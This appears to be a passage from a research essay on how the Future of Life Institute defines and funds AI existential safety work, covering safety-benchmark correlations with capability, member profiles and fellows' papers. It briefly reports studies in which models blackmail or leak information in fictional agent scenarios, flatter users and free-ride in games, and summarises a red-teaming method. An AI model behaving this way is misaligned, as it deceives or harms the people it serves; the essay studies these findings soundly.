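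It can be hard to decide which research the exclusion covers, because research that makes a system safer can also make it more competent. A machine can't observe its user's wishes directly, so it has to act on partial information about them. Better methods for doing this could make the machine safer by helping it recognize when it has misunderstood, but the same methods could also improve a trading program or a military drone. FLI's example of work that does not automatically count is therefore close to a problem that many safety researchers want to solve.

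Ren and colleagues tried to replace arguments about such cases with measurement. They worked mainly with 26 chat models, the most capable of which date from early 2024, and collected their scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the scores in a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, which they called PC₁. The capabilities score of model *i* is

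(*B* · PC₁)ᵢ.

The capabilities score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A Spearman correlation compares how two measures rank the models. A value of 100% means the rankings are the same, −100% means they are reversed, and 0% means they have no consistent relation. For comparison, the 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They treated any correlation below 40% as low.

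In the table, a higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
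| Chatbot Arena | Users vote for its answers over another model's | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It avoids stereotyped guesses when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power score | It avoids seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
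| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress in safety. The results also complicate FLI's two exclusions. Scores on most of the bias benchmarks had little to do with capability, whereas scores on the benchmarks for "alignment" with human preferences were closely correlated with it. So bias research, which FLI excludes as work on a lesser harm, was easier to separate from general capability than some research that people call AI safety.

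A property can be important even if it correlates highly with general capability. Ren and colleagues argued that if a property improves as models grow, safety researchers can leave it to the companies and work on problems that growth won't solve. A benchmark with a low correlation measures something other than general capability, but what it measures may have no bearing on existential risk.

The choice of measure can also affect how strongly a result correlates with accuracy. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of such days. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways on the same test of knowledge. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that isolates the calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score combines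 the calibration error with a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. An applicant who promised better Brier scores might therefore deliver a more accurate model whose confidence matched its accuracy no better than before.

### Later tests of safety scores

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. R-Judge's official score had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels harmless, had a correlation of only 0.16. As Ren and colleagues found for calibration, whether a safety score correlates with capability depends on how it is calculated.

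A more basic fault was that a program could do well on the official score, F1, by labeling every record unsafe. F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, this program catches all of them and π of its warnings are correct, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those models could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent and the program could not. FLI accepts benchmarks as a contribution to existential safety, so a flaw like this could lead a project to reward the wrong thing.

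Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with correlations from small groups of models. Specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU on their first nine models, but only 0.16 on 20. An apparent conflict between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 on seven models, disappeared on 18. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their largest correlations probably don't have this problem, but the middling ones could change with a different selection of models. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and describe their analyses as exploratory.

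Their results on misbehaviour are less settled. They put models in fictional scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to behave worse, but the correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40 models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports preliminary evidence in several of them of a link between capability and risk. More capable models were easier to attack in some benchmarks and misbehaved more on their own initiative in others.

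Capability and safety are linked partly because of what safety means. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. That judgement doesn't require GPT-5 to have any tendency to misbehave. FLI therefore has a good reason to exclude work that only makes models more capable, even when that work improves their scores for truthfulness or moral knowledge.

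Ren and colleagues' work also bears on the coherent-plan exception. For most of the areas they studied, they gave plausible arguments for and against treating the area as distinct safety research, and found that these arguments were poor predictors of the measured correlations. FLI's reviewers have to rely largely on such arguments. An applicant could strengthen a plan with a small pilot study showing that the method improves a model's safety without changing its general ability. That would address the suspicion that the project is really capability research, but the link to existential risk would still rest on argument.

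### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the hardest case for the exclusion of general competence. In its usual form, people choose the better of two answers from a language model. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the second model. The method made language models better at following instructions, but it also made them more useful and therefore easier to sell.

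Researchers disagree about whether training language models to follow instructions with human feedback counts as safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include a well-known paper on the method among their representative examples of work on the risk that people lack control over AI. Defenders of such work distinguish what a system can do from how readily people can direct it towards a goal. They argue that the method makes systems easier to direct, which is necessary for safety however capable the systems become.

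Critch argued in 2020 that learning people's preferences would mostly help companies make products people want and advertisements they click on. He thought progress in alignment would also speed up the release of powerful systems, leaving less time to negotiate treaties on their use. The high correlations for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena support the more modest claim that popular measures of preference mainly detect capability. Ren and colleagues compared finished models, so the correlations don't show how much the training method itself contributed to safety or competence.

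The early research would probably have met FLI's definition. Researchers could have presented it under the second part as a way to give AI systems objectives that are hard to write down, so that the systems don't pursue a crude substitute. FLI excludes work that increases competence but has no rule for work that improves both safety and competence, so the later commercial benefits would not have counted against the research, though Critch would have considered them a drawback.

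For a student starting now, whether work on human feedback counts depends on the problem. Using human feedback to make a model write better code is work on general competence. A student could instead examine why models trained on people's approval flatter their users, and try to reduce the flattery without making the model less capable. In Ren and colleagues' data, sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so companies could not expect to fix it by building larger ones. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes a newer approach in which people experience the later consequences of an exchange before they rate it. Someone might approve of a confident recommendation at first, then mark it down after learning it was wrong. If this worked, training would reward convincing falsehoods less, which is close to FLI's example of objectives that do not encourage deception.

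A student could also study where learning from human feedback fails. Three Future of Life Institute fellows co-wrote a 2023 paper on the method's open problems and fundamental limitations, which the institute lists among its fellows' results. Such work is easier to classify as existential safety research than an improvement to the method, because it can give people reasons not to rely on human feedback without itself making any system more competent.

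## The public list of affiliated researchers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists the members of its AI Existential Safety Community on its website, with a short profile of each. Members are professors and other researchers from very different fields, and they explain publicly, usually in a paragraph or two, how their work relates to AI existential safety. Fellowship applicants have to make a similar case to FLI by persuading it that their project would reduce existential risk.

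### How the Community works

Researchers apply for membership through the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) grants site. FLI reviews applications three times a year and publishes the research interests and academic contact details of everyone it accepts. Fellows become members automatically. FLI wants the list to bring existing researchers together and to encourage newcomers, who can look through it for research topics and career opportunities.

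Members get invitations to conferences and other events on AI existential safety, and they can apply for up to $3,000 a year for travel. The 2025 rules required them to be visiting another member or attending an event focused on AI existential safety, and they were supposed to apply only if they had no other travel money. FLI reviewed applications monthly and promised an answer within a week of each review. If a trip served the programme's goals, FLI would refuse only to avoid paying for many people to attend the same event. Travellers had to send a brief report afterwards, with any slides or proceedings, or lose future support. Because these rules cover the trip rather than the traveller's own research, a member whose work had little to do with existential risk could still get funding to attend a workshop on it.

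The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tells fellowship applicants to use the list when looking for a faculty mentor. The fellowship rules require the support of a mentor or adviser but don't require that person to be a member, although FLI presents funding for students as a benefit of membership. FLI accepts applicants from anywhere in the world, but in September 2026 the list had no professors in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

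The rules and one recent award together are good evidence that a mentor did not have to be a member. Joie Zhang, a PhD fellow in the class of 2026, is at the University of Washington, and the list had no professor there that September, though Zhang could have an additional adviser elsewhere.

### Free students and postdocs

The Future of Life Institute's application page lists "Free students & postdocs" first among the benefits of membership. A PhD fellow at an American university receives a stipend of $40,000 a year, or $200,000 over five years, and FLI also pays the tuition and fees. A postdoc receives a stipend of $80,000 a year, or $240,000 over three years. Without a fellowship, this money would often have to come from their professor's grants or from the department.

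Professors can ask for a place on the list without changing their research, and their answers can be short. The published answers of Clark Barrett, a professor at Stanford, total 65 words. Because applying takes so little work, professors have a reason to describe what they already do as existential safety research. Someone who studies errors in image recognition, for example, could truthfully write that reliable perception will matter in more powerful systems. They would also have some reason to exaggerate the connection, which would be what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

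Joining the list doesn't bring in any money by itself, which weakens the incentive to join. A student or postdoc still has to win a fellowship under the stricter definition. FLI's PhD class of 2026 in AI existential safety has three members, so most of the professors on the list could not have gained a student from that class. A public profile may also be uncomfortable for a professor whose colleagues think talk of human extinction is silly.

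Professors' students have had no new round to enter since the pause in 2026, but in September the Future of Life Institute was still inviting professors "interested in free funding" to apply for membership.

None of this is evidence that any particular professor relabelled old work. To find out, someone would have to compare a professor's research before and after joining.

### An easier condition for entry

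FLI's application page is addressed to AI researchers "interested in ensuring that AGI, if ever developed, is safe and beneficial". The fellowship definition is stricter. It applies to a person's research, while an interest is enough to meet the condition on the application page. It also concerns existential catastrophe, while "safe and beneficial" could include preventing small accidents or sharing the profits of AI more fairly. An engineer who develops software for scheduling hospital beds and hopes that AGI will turn out well meets the condition on the page, but the engineer's research would not qualify for a fellowship.

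The invitation mentions only AGI, while the definition also covers less general systems. The words "if ever developed" also include people who doubt that anyone will build AGI.

FLI has given different descriptions of who can join the list. On its Community page, it invites researchers "working on AI existential safety", which is closer to the fellowship definition. In another invitation, it describes a mission that motivates research in many disciplines, from economics and law to verification and security, a range about as broad as that of its 2015 grants.

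A lower bar for members is sensible because FLI gives each one only a web page and perhaps $3,000 a year, while a PhD fellow costs it more than $200,000. If a member's work turns out to be irrelevant, FLI loses little, and the member may meet others at a workshop and become interested in more relevant problems. However, FLI doesn't publish any criteria for judging membership applications, so outsiders can't tell how strictly its reviewers apply any of these wordings.

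### Who is on the list

In April 2024, the Future of Life Institute listed 34 faculty members and 50 other researchers. By September 2026, it listed 63 faculty members, the original 34 plus 29 new ones. It later added a 64th, Fazl Barez of Oxford, who had been among the other researchers in 2024.

Thirty-six of the 63 faculty work at institutions in the United States, ten in Britain, seven in continental Europe, six in Canada and four in Australia. Carnegie Mellon has four, and Berkeley, Cambridge, Oxford and Toronto have three each, so these five universities account for just over a quarter of the total.

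Most of the faculty are computer scientists. In 2024, there were at least three exceptions: the philosopher Steve Petersen; Paul Salmon, who studies how people and technical systems work together; and Michael Hippke, who lectures at an observatory. By September 2026, the list had nearly doubled in length, and FLI had added at least four more people from outside computing, in law, philosophy, ethics and survey research. Such people made up roughly a tenth of the faculty on both dates, although job titles don't always show a person's field.

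Zhijing Jin, one of the new professors, was a fellow in the class of 2022. Jin is now an assistant professor at Toronto and could mentor later fellows.

### How members link their work to existential risk

FLI asks members why they care about AI existential safety and which of their research interests are relevant to it, and publishes the answers on each member's page. The wording of the second question changed from "relevant to" in older profiles to "related to" in newer ones, which is slightly easier to satisfy. Only research counts under the fellowship definition, and some members who give strong reasons for concern describe research that has little to do with existential catastrophe.

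Karina Vold, a philosopher at Toronto, co-wrote a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics* on how AI poses an existential risk, which fits the first part of the definition almost exactly. The chapter covers three commonly cited reasons: people might fail to control advanced AI, a race to develop it might cause global disruption, and someone might turn it into a weapon. Vold says the chapter, written in 2019, was meant partly for philosophers and other academics who still needed convincing.

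Michael Hippke, of Sonneberg Observatory, lists three topics without explaining them. One is "AI box confinement", which means keeping a powerful system on a sealed computer so that it can't affect the world. Another is the speed of an AI "takeoff" given a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that already exists when someone discovers a better algorithm. With a large overhang, a new system could improve or multiply quickly because nobody would have to build more chips first.

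Hippke also asks whether Landauer's limit could cause an "AI winter", a long slump in AI research. The limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If physical limits slowed AI down, people would have more time to make it safe. All three topics bear on how people might lose control of AI or how fast that could happen, so Hippke, a lecturer at an observatory, comes closer to the first part of FLI's definition than some of the computer scientists do.

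Roman Yampolskiy, who directs a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, studies the theoretical limits on explaining, predicting and controlling advanced AI. This work is relevant under either part of the definition if the limits have practical consequences. His concern is broader than FLI's because he also wants to prevent extreme suffering, on Earth and beyond.

#### From today's systems to later ones

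Several members work on current systems and argue that their methods will matter more as AI improves. Samuel Bowman, whose group at New York University works with language models, expects people to use AI for increasingly important tasks even if nobody has conclusively shown that it is robust, which could lead to catastrophic accidents. He also thinks more powerful systems could share building blocks with today's, so it is worth finding dangerous failures now and developing ways to prevent them that will still work later.

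Bowman's profile also helps students looking for a mentor. He says his group does benchmarking, data collection, work on human feedback and empirical analysis, and he offers to co-advise students who want to use other methods.

Barrett gives much less detail. He believes that techniques for understanding complex AI systems will also be crucial for reducing existential risk. He may well be right, but under FLI's definition interpretability counts only to the extent that it helps predict catastrophic behaviour. A fellowship applicant who said no more than Barrett does would leave out the main part of the argument.

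Alessandro Abate, at Oxford, has a background in formal verification. His group develops methods that provide mathematical certificates of safety for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. He thinks that what engineers have learned about preventing failures in aircraft and critical infrastructure could help prevent severe failures when many AI systems interact with people. But he calls it "perhaps draconian" to think of existential risks already, and argues only that engineers should be aware of how far AI might develop.

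In a project funded by the Australian Research Council, Salmon's team at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia models the risks of two hypothetical future AGIs, one that flies an uncrewed combat aircraft and one that manages road traffic. The team then recommends controls for designers, companies and governments. Traffic accidents are close to FLI's example of harm that does not automatically count, but Salmon studies how to manage AGI, and he thinks some of its risks are existential. To qualify for a fellowship, a similar project would have to identify those risks and distinguish them from the risk of crashes.

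#### Different expectations about the danger

FLI has accepted researchers with very different views of existential risk from AI. Kaylene Stocking, at Berkeley, isn't sure it will be a problem in her lifetime "or even several lifetimes from now", while Lucy Farnik, at Bristol, thinks AI is by far the most likely way for humanity to go extinct in the near future. Stocking wants AI systems to reason explicitly about cause and effect, so that people can audit their decisions more easily. Farnik works on monitoring models through their internal states, and hopes this will make it safer to use AI systems to solve the alignment problem.

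Their research could serve similar purposes despite the disagreement. The second part of FLI's definition doesn't require an estimate of when a catastrophe might happen, so Stocking's uncertainty would not exclude her work. Jobst Heitzig, in Potsdam, worked on climate and sustainability until 2023, then changed fields because of the stakes and his frustration with the lack of collective action. He now designs AI agents with fixed decision rules that should make them safe from the start, and this work also fits the second part.

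#### Looser connections

Michael Noetel, at the University of Queensland, considers AI the most likely existential risk of the coming century and fears that his children may not have long lives. As examples of his research, he gives a catalogue of AI risks called the AI Risk Repository and a survey on those risks. He mentions a presentation at a United Nations meeting and a citation by the Australian government. This is evidence that policymakers noticed the work, but he does not explain how either project would reduce existential risk.

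Michele Neitz, of the University of San Francisco's law school, worries that lawyers think of AI mainly as a tool for research and writing. She wants to teach them about AI's large-scale risks because many government officials are lawyers. But the example of research in her profile is a blog post from a project on "democratized AI", informed by a United Nations discussion group on Latin America and the Caribbean. The first part of the definition allows for legal research, but Neitz's profile contains no argument about a catastrophe.

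Steve Petersen, at Niagara University, lists as interests the philosophy of how machines could learn human values and the question of where sentience begins in physical systems. The first is plainly relevant. The second could help people decide whether machines might be worthy heirs to humanity, but Petersen does not make that connection himself.

Linard Arquint, at the National University of Singapore, explains that the subject matters because nobody has a formal specification of "beneficial", or a way to check that an AI system meets one, and a mistake could be irreversible. His research example is a proof about ordinary software, an algorithm written in Go that generates cryptographic keys. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, failed several times to adapt an existing proof, which led Arquint to discover that the program did not match its specification. He corrected the program and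 proved the new version correct.

Better proofs about software might help contain dangerous AI agents, but Arquint presents his result mainly as a success for AI in verification. Attaullah Abbasi's work at the research centre J-PAL is even less directly connected to existential safety. He is helping to make randomized trials of AI interventions more efficient, and claims this as a contribution to the field. Such a trial could measure whether an AI tutor helps or harms pupils. To connect these trials to existential catastrophe, Abbasi would have to show that an effect measured in a trial predicts a much larger one that nobody can test.

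### A guest post about schools

*The Impact of AI in Education* (Cozens, 2025), an article FLI published on its own website, is the contribution hardest to reconcile with the definition. It discusses deepfakes that pupils make of classmates and teachers, companies' use of children's data, and what schools should teach. Cozens is a member of the Community and advises British schools on AI. FLI introduces such posts as members' writing "on the topics of their work".

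Cozens makes no argument about existential risk. He mentions once that pooling pupils' data could increase the effects of "AI misalignment", but does not explain how. He also treats the California governor's veto of SB 1047 as evidence that governments neglect children's digital safety, though he describes the bill as being about catastrophic harms from advanced AI.

This work would not automatically count under the fellowship definition. A researcher could try to extend Cozens's worry that a personalized chatbot might distort a pupil's view of the world, by arguing that if a few companies' systems taught most children, whole societies could gradually lose the ability to recognize and correct their mistakes. The researcher would still have to explain why the loss would be permanent and how to study it.

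FLI admits people to the Community, not individual works, and members are free to write about other things, so the article is poor evidence that FLI considers AI in schools part of existential safety. FLI's interests also extend beyond its fellowships. In 2026, it began working with Florida's state agencies on harms from AI companion apps. Still, a newcomer who found the article through the Community page would reasonably take it as an example of the field.

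### Does the idea of boundary-work fit?

Sociologists have studied how people decide what belongs in a field. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) asked how scientists distinguish science from other activities in practice, instead of searching, as philosophers had, for a feature that only science has. He used "boundary-work" for the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to set it apart. Jobs, money and authority depend on where the line is drawn. He noted that funders draw such lines too, since some physicists but no psychics can get grants under the US National Science Foundation's standards. He expected the same style of argument to appear between specialties within science.

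The fellowship definition fits this description fairly well. FLI explains existential safety research partly by contrasting it with research on car collisions and racial discrimination, and funds only the former. The Community fits less well, because none of the three goals that Gieryn identified as encouraging boundary-work quite matches what FLI does with the list.

Researchers sometimes draw boundaries around their field to keep authority and resources for insiders, treating rivals as amateurs or frauds. Anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh did this to the phrenologists, who claimed to read people's character from their skulls. FLI doesn't publish the names of rejected applicants or disparage people outside the Community, and it now says that some research it excludes from the fellowships is valuable.

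Scientists may also want to protect their independence by blaming others for the harmful uses of their work. Nothing in the Community's rules or benefits helps them do this.

The remaining goal, expanding into areas that other professions claim, comes closest to fitting FLI, which has brought in people from law, philosophy and human factors. But Gieryn describes people expanding by sharpening the contrast with their rivals, and FLI softens it. Abate, for example, can belong to the Community and remain a verification researcher.

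Gieryn better explains why a boundary moves. In 1982, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences opposed government controls on scientific publication. It separated basic university research from military technology when arguing against the controls, but emphasized the practical benefits of basic research when hinting that universities needed more money. FLI likewise uses a strict boundary to award fellowships, which protects a limited budget, and a looser one to attract members, which makes a young field look larger and more welcoming.

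Gieryn did not think such flexibility implied bad faith, because science really is both pure and applied. By the same reasoning, Abate could honestly describe the same method as aircraft safety work to an aviation funder and as AI safety work to FLI, since it may be useful for both.

### What the list signalled, and what absence means

Students could use the list to find professors who might agree to supervise them. It also showed other professors that colleagues at Berkeley, Oxford and Stanford were willing to be publicly associated with the term "existential safety". That may have mattered most to junior academics who feared for their reputations.

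A researcher who helped FLI review PhD applications later thanked it publicly for the list. Before that, the researcher wrote, there were only some hard-to-find spreadsheets, and it was unclear whether the people in them wanted to be known for this work. The list improved the field's reputation, clarified the academic route into it, and helped people who lived far from its main centres. The researcher also credited FLI with introducing them to Victor Veitch, a professor at Chicago. The two applied for postdoctoral grants together, but the researcher then postponed the plan.

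This favourable testimony comes from a participant who wanted to express thanks. It is good evidence that FLI brought two researchers together, but little evidence of what academics outside the Community think. The same reviewer found that most of the PhD applications came from a handful of universities, so the list had probably not done much to spread interest beyond them.

The list is better evidence of what people wrote when they joined than of what they work on now. All 34 faculty members from April 2024 were still there more than two years later, and some details are out of date. For example, Petersen's post is still associate professor in his profile but full professor on the list. Joining also doesn't commit anyone to FLI's definition. Burden was listed among the researchers in 2024, a year after his history of the field defined AI existential safety in Critch's words.

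Absence from the list shows even less, because researchers had to apply. Some may not have heard of the list, may have had enough money for students, or may not have wanted a public profile. Andrew Critch was not on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) list in April 2024, although his co-author David Krueger was. Zhijing Jin, a fellow, was also missing, although fellows become members automatically. FLI may have been slow to add Jin, or the page may have cut off the alphabetical list after 50 names.

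## What the fellowships funded and whether they changed research

FLI spends far more on a fellow than on a Community member, so the fellowships are better evidence of which research it thought worth funding. The first round attracted almost 100 applications. According to FLI, an external panel of 25 academics chose eight PhD students and one postdoc. FLI's announcement did not name the panelists.

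The classes after 2022 were much smaller. The Future of Life Institute now lists 17 PhD fellows: eight in the class of 2022, two in each of the next three classes, and three in the class of 2026. An earlier version of the list had 15 names, including three in the class of 2023. One of those three was Yawen Duan, then listed at Cambridge and now listed at Oxford in the class of 2026. The institute doesn't explain the change of class, but Duan may have deferred the award.

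FLI also lists four postdocs: Nisan Stiennon (2022), Peter Park (2023), and Nandi Schoots and Ekdeep Singh Lubana (2024). That makes 21 fellows in AI existential safety, nine of them from the first round. The later classes may be smaller because fewer good students applied, reviewers became stricter or FLI had less to spend. It isn't possible to tell which from the number of applications for 2022 alone.

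### How the fellows' topics fit the definition

The table sorts 17 of the 21 fellows by the clause that best fits their stated research. It leaves out Duan, Park, Schoots and Lubana, for whom FLI's lists give no topic. The 2022 topics come from FLI's announcement, and the later ones mostly from profiles written by FLI or the fellows. Several fellows could go in more than one row.

| Best-fitting clause | Fellows | Stated research |
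|---|---|---|
| First part: dangerous properties and ways to measure them | Jared Moore | Whether language models can reason about other minds, and their tendency to deceive |
| Interpretability and verification | Stephen Casper, Kayo Yin, Angira Sharma | Interpretable and robust AI; the internals of language models |
| Objectives that don't reward dangerous behaviour | Usman Anwar, Xin Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein | Learning what an AI system must never do; safe reinforcement learning; aligning very powerful AI; goals that survive a change of conditions |
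| Mathematical formalisms | Nisan Stiennon, Caspar Oesterheld | The theory of ideal agents; game theory for AI systems with conflicting aims |
| Cybersecurity | Lisa Thiergart | Securing AI data centres |
| General wording of the second part | Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Luke Bailey, Samyak Jain, Joie Zhang | Robustness; anomaly detection; how neural networks generalize; safety among several AI systems |
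| Coherent-plan exception | Zhijing Jin | Language technology for social good; causality |

Only Moore's research fits the first part of the definition better than the rest, and even that is experimental computer science. None of the 17 lists estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe or explaining how one would happen as a main topic. The first part takes up about half of the definition's opening, but the awards hardly reflect it. FLI's emphasis on technical work may have discouraged applicants who study these questions, or the reviewers may have preferred other proposals.

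Five fellows fit the second part of the definition without matching any of its examples, mostly because they work on robustness. Robustness is easy to connect to existential risk, since a safeguard that fails under attack won't bring the risk to extremely low levels. But it also improves ordinary products, so the work's relevance to existential risk depends largely on which failures a student studies.

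Samyak Jain studies how neural networks learn and why they generalize. According to his Future of Life Institute (FLI) profile, he considers this work critical for designing models aligned with human values. That sentence is the profile's only link to safety, and it does not establish that the work fits FLI's definition. FLI's reviewers, however, had a research statement of up to three pages, where Jain could have made a much fuller case.

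Some fellows also do work that the definition doesn't cover. Yin studies the internals of large language models and develops language models for signed languages, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Kayo Yin*. The second project could help deaf people but has no obvious connection to existential catastrophe. A fellowship pays for a student's living costs and tuition, so it will often support a few projects like this as well as the ones in the proposal.

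None of these fellows clearly matched the cybersecurity example until the class of 2026. MATS's page *Lisa Thiergart* describes her work on SL5, a project that brought together more than 100 security specialists to plan how AI data centres could, by 2028, withstand attacks from states. Before that she led the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute that has long worked on existential risk from AI.

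### Papers by the fellows

FLI lists 15 papers as results of the PhD fellowships. Eleven come from the Jinesis AI Lab, which Jin runs, and appear under the heading "AI Safety Papers". The other four name Casper, Chen, Anwar or Duan, so 12 of the 17 fellows have no paper on the list. For the postdocs, FLI has "No results to show yet". This record of the fellows' publications is clearly incomplete.

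It is also not evidence that FLI checked each paper against its definition. One of Jin's papers, on how language models handle exceptions to moral rules, appeared at NeurIPS 2022. Submissions closed that May, before FLI announced the fellowship, so the award probably had little influence on the paper.

#### Papers that fit easily

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Casper and colleagues, reviews what can go wrong at each stage of the method. The paper separates faults that better practice could fix from those that would remain even then. For example, people can't reliably judge answers to questions that are too hard for them, and a single score can't represent the values of people who disagree.

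This is close to FLI's example of a set of technical problems whose solutions would reduce existential risk. Readers still have to work out part of the connection to existential risk themselves, because many of the same faults also make chatbots annoying or unfair. The faults matter for existential risk if developers use the method to control much more capable systems.

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), also by Casper and colleagues, is about red-teaming a model when nobody has a ready-made test for the bad behaviour. The researchers sampled a wide range of the model's outputs, had people label examples, trained a classifier on those labels, and then trained another model to write prompts that triggered the behaviour. In one experiment they looked for false statements by GPT-3, using 20,000 statements that people had labelled as commonly known to be true, commonly known to be false, or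 neither.

GPT-3's false statements were not an existential risk. The method still fits the definition because it doesn't require researchers to know in advance exactly what failure they are looking for, and people testing a new system often won't know. Its weak point is the labelling, because the classifier won't learn to recognize dangerous outputs that the people labelling them can't recognize.

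#### Papers that need a further argument

Pandey and colleagues collected 585 requests for *SocialHarmBench* (2025), covering 34 countries and topics such as propaganda, political manipulation and the falsification of history. They found that models with publicly available weights often complied, and one small model almost always did in several categories. The benchmark measures a real danger, but most propaganda campaigns are not existential catastrophes.

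An applicant could try to connect the benchmark to a permanent dictatorship by arguing that a regime needs many people to write propaganda and watch its opponents, that some of them refuse, and that an obedient AI system removes this obstacle. Testing this argument would require finding out whether refusals by AI would hold back a government that could train its own model. SocialHarmBench can't measure that, so it would need the coherent-plan exception or a generous reading of the first part.

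In their paper on human rights, Samway and colleagues gave language models scenarios in which someone proposes to limit a right. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones, and their answers varied with the language of the question. If governments came to rely on such models for advice, this tendency might make it easier for them to remove people's protections. The paper measures a property of AI systems, as FLI's second example under the first part requires, but gives no evidence that the property significantly changes the probability of a permanent loss.

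Cross-country content moderation is the hardest of these subjects to fit under the definition. Yadav, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which Twitter posts had been withheld in particular countries, then tried to explain the predictions. They found patterns that differed between countries and over time. The research uses AI mainly as a tool for studying censorship by people. It could be useful to anyone worried about censorship, but a plan to reduce existential risk would have to supply almost all of its connection to the definition.

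#### A risk that none of FLI's examples mentions

Another paper from Jin's lab, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), reports that language models trained to reason at length become free-riders in public goods games. Suppose four players have $10 each and can put any of it into a shared pot, which the organizer doubles and divides equally. If everyone gives everything, each ends with $20. If one player gives nothing while the others give everything, that player ends with $25 and the others with $15 each. A selfish player gives nothing, because each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the player who gave it.

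This matters for existential safety if AI systems come to manage things that people depend on and can't agree to preserve them. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Vincent Conitzer*, the Carnegie Mellon professor expects AI systems to interact more and more with one another, with little chance for people to mediate. He fears this could lead to outcomes far worse for every party than cooperation would bring. Oesterheld, a fellow at the same university, works on the safety of AI agents with conflicting objectives, according to FLI's *Caspar Oesterheld*. FLI therefore funded work on competition among AI systems, although FLI's technical examples don't mention it.

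### Did the money bring in new people?

FLI says its fellows have made "a deep and lasting impact", but that doesn't show what the fellows would have done without the fellowships. Suppose the number of students at a university who say they study deception by AI rises from two to five. The three newcomers might have gone into finance if nobody had offered them a place. They might already have been in the department and dropped other topics. Or they might have been studying misleading outputs for years and only now begun to call them deception, in which case the amount of research on deception hasn't changed.

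Many of the fellows were already in the AI safety field before they won, so the fellowship cannot have introduced them to it. Casper, Chen, Jenner and Bailey had spent time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Zhang had a place at MATS, and Thiergart had led a team at MIRI.

Anwar's case is the best documented because his research before the award is public. The first version of *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* dates from November 2020, eight months before FLI announced the programme. The paper describes a way for an AI agent to learn what it must not do by watching another agent that obeys the rules.

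Suppose a warehouse robot could save time by crossing a walkway but always takes a longer route. If a robot with no rule against crossing would take the shortcut 90% of the time, ten detours in a row would have a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A rule against crossing the walkway would explain all ten. The method searches for the constraints that make the observed behaviour most likely, which is useful when people find such rules hard to write down.

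*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gave "AI safety" as its first motivation in slides from July 2021, and reported that the learned constraints transferred to agents with different bodies and dynamics. Anwar was then at a university in Lahore. A year later FLI announced his fellowship at Cambridge, listing inverse constrained reinforcement learning first among his topics. He had not changed his topic or added a safety motivation to old work to suit the call.

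The fellowship may still have made a large difference to him. It could have helped him get to Cambridge, or let him spend five years on safety when he would otherwise have spent part of that time on something else. But the Future of Life Institute's *Usman Anwar* notes that he is also an Open Philanthropy AI Fellow, as are Chen, Jenner, Treutlein and Jin, which makes five of the eight PhD fellows in the first class. Bailey, in *Luke Bailey*, thanks both FLI and a Stanford fellowship for supporting him. When two funders support the same student, neither can take full credit for the student's work, though the awards may cover different costs or years.

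The programme could bring people into the field who never appear on the list of fellows. Chen and Jin, who "strongly recommend" the fellowship, wrote that FLI would invite shortlisted applicants to a session about research groups suited to this work. A student who attended and joined one of those groups would be a success for the programme, even if they then lost the competition.

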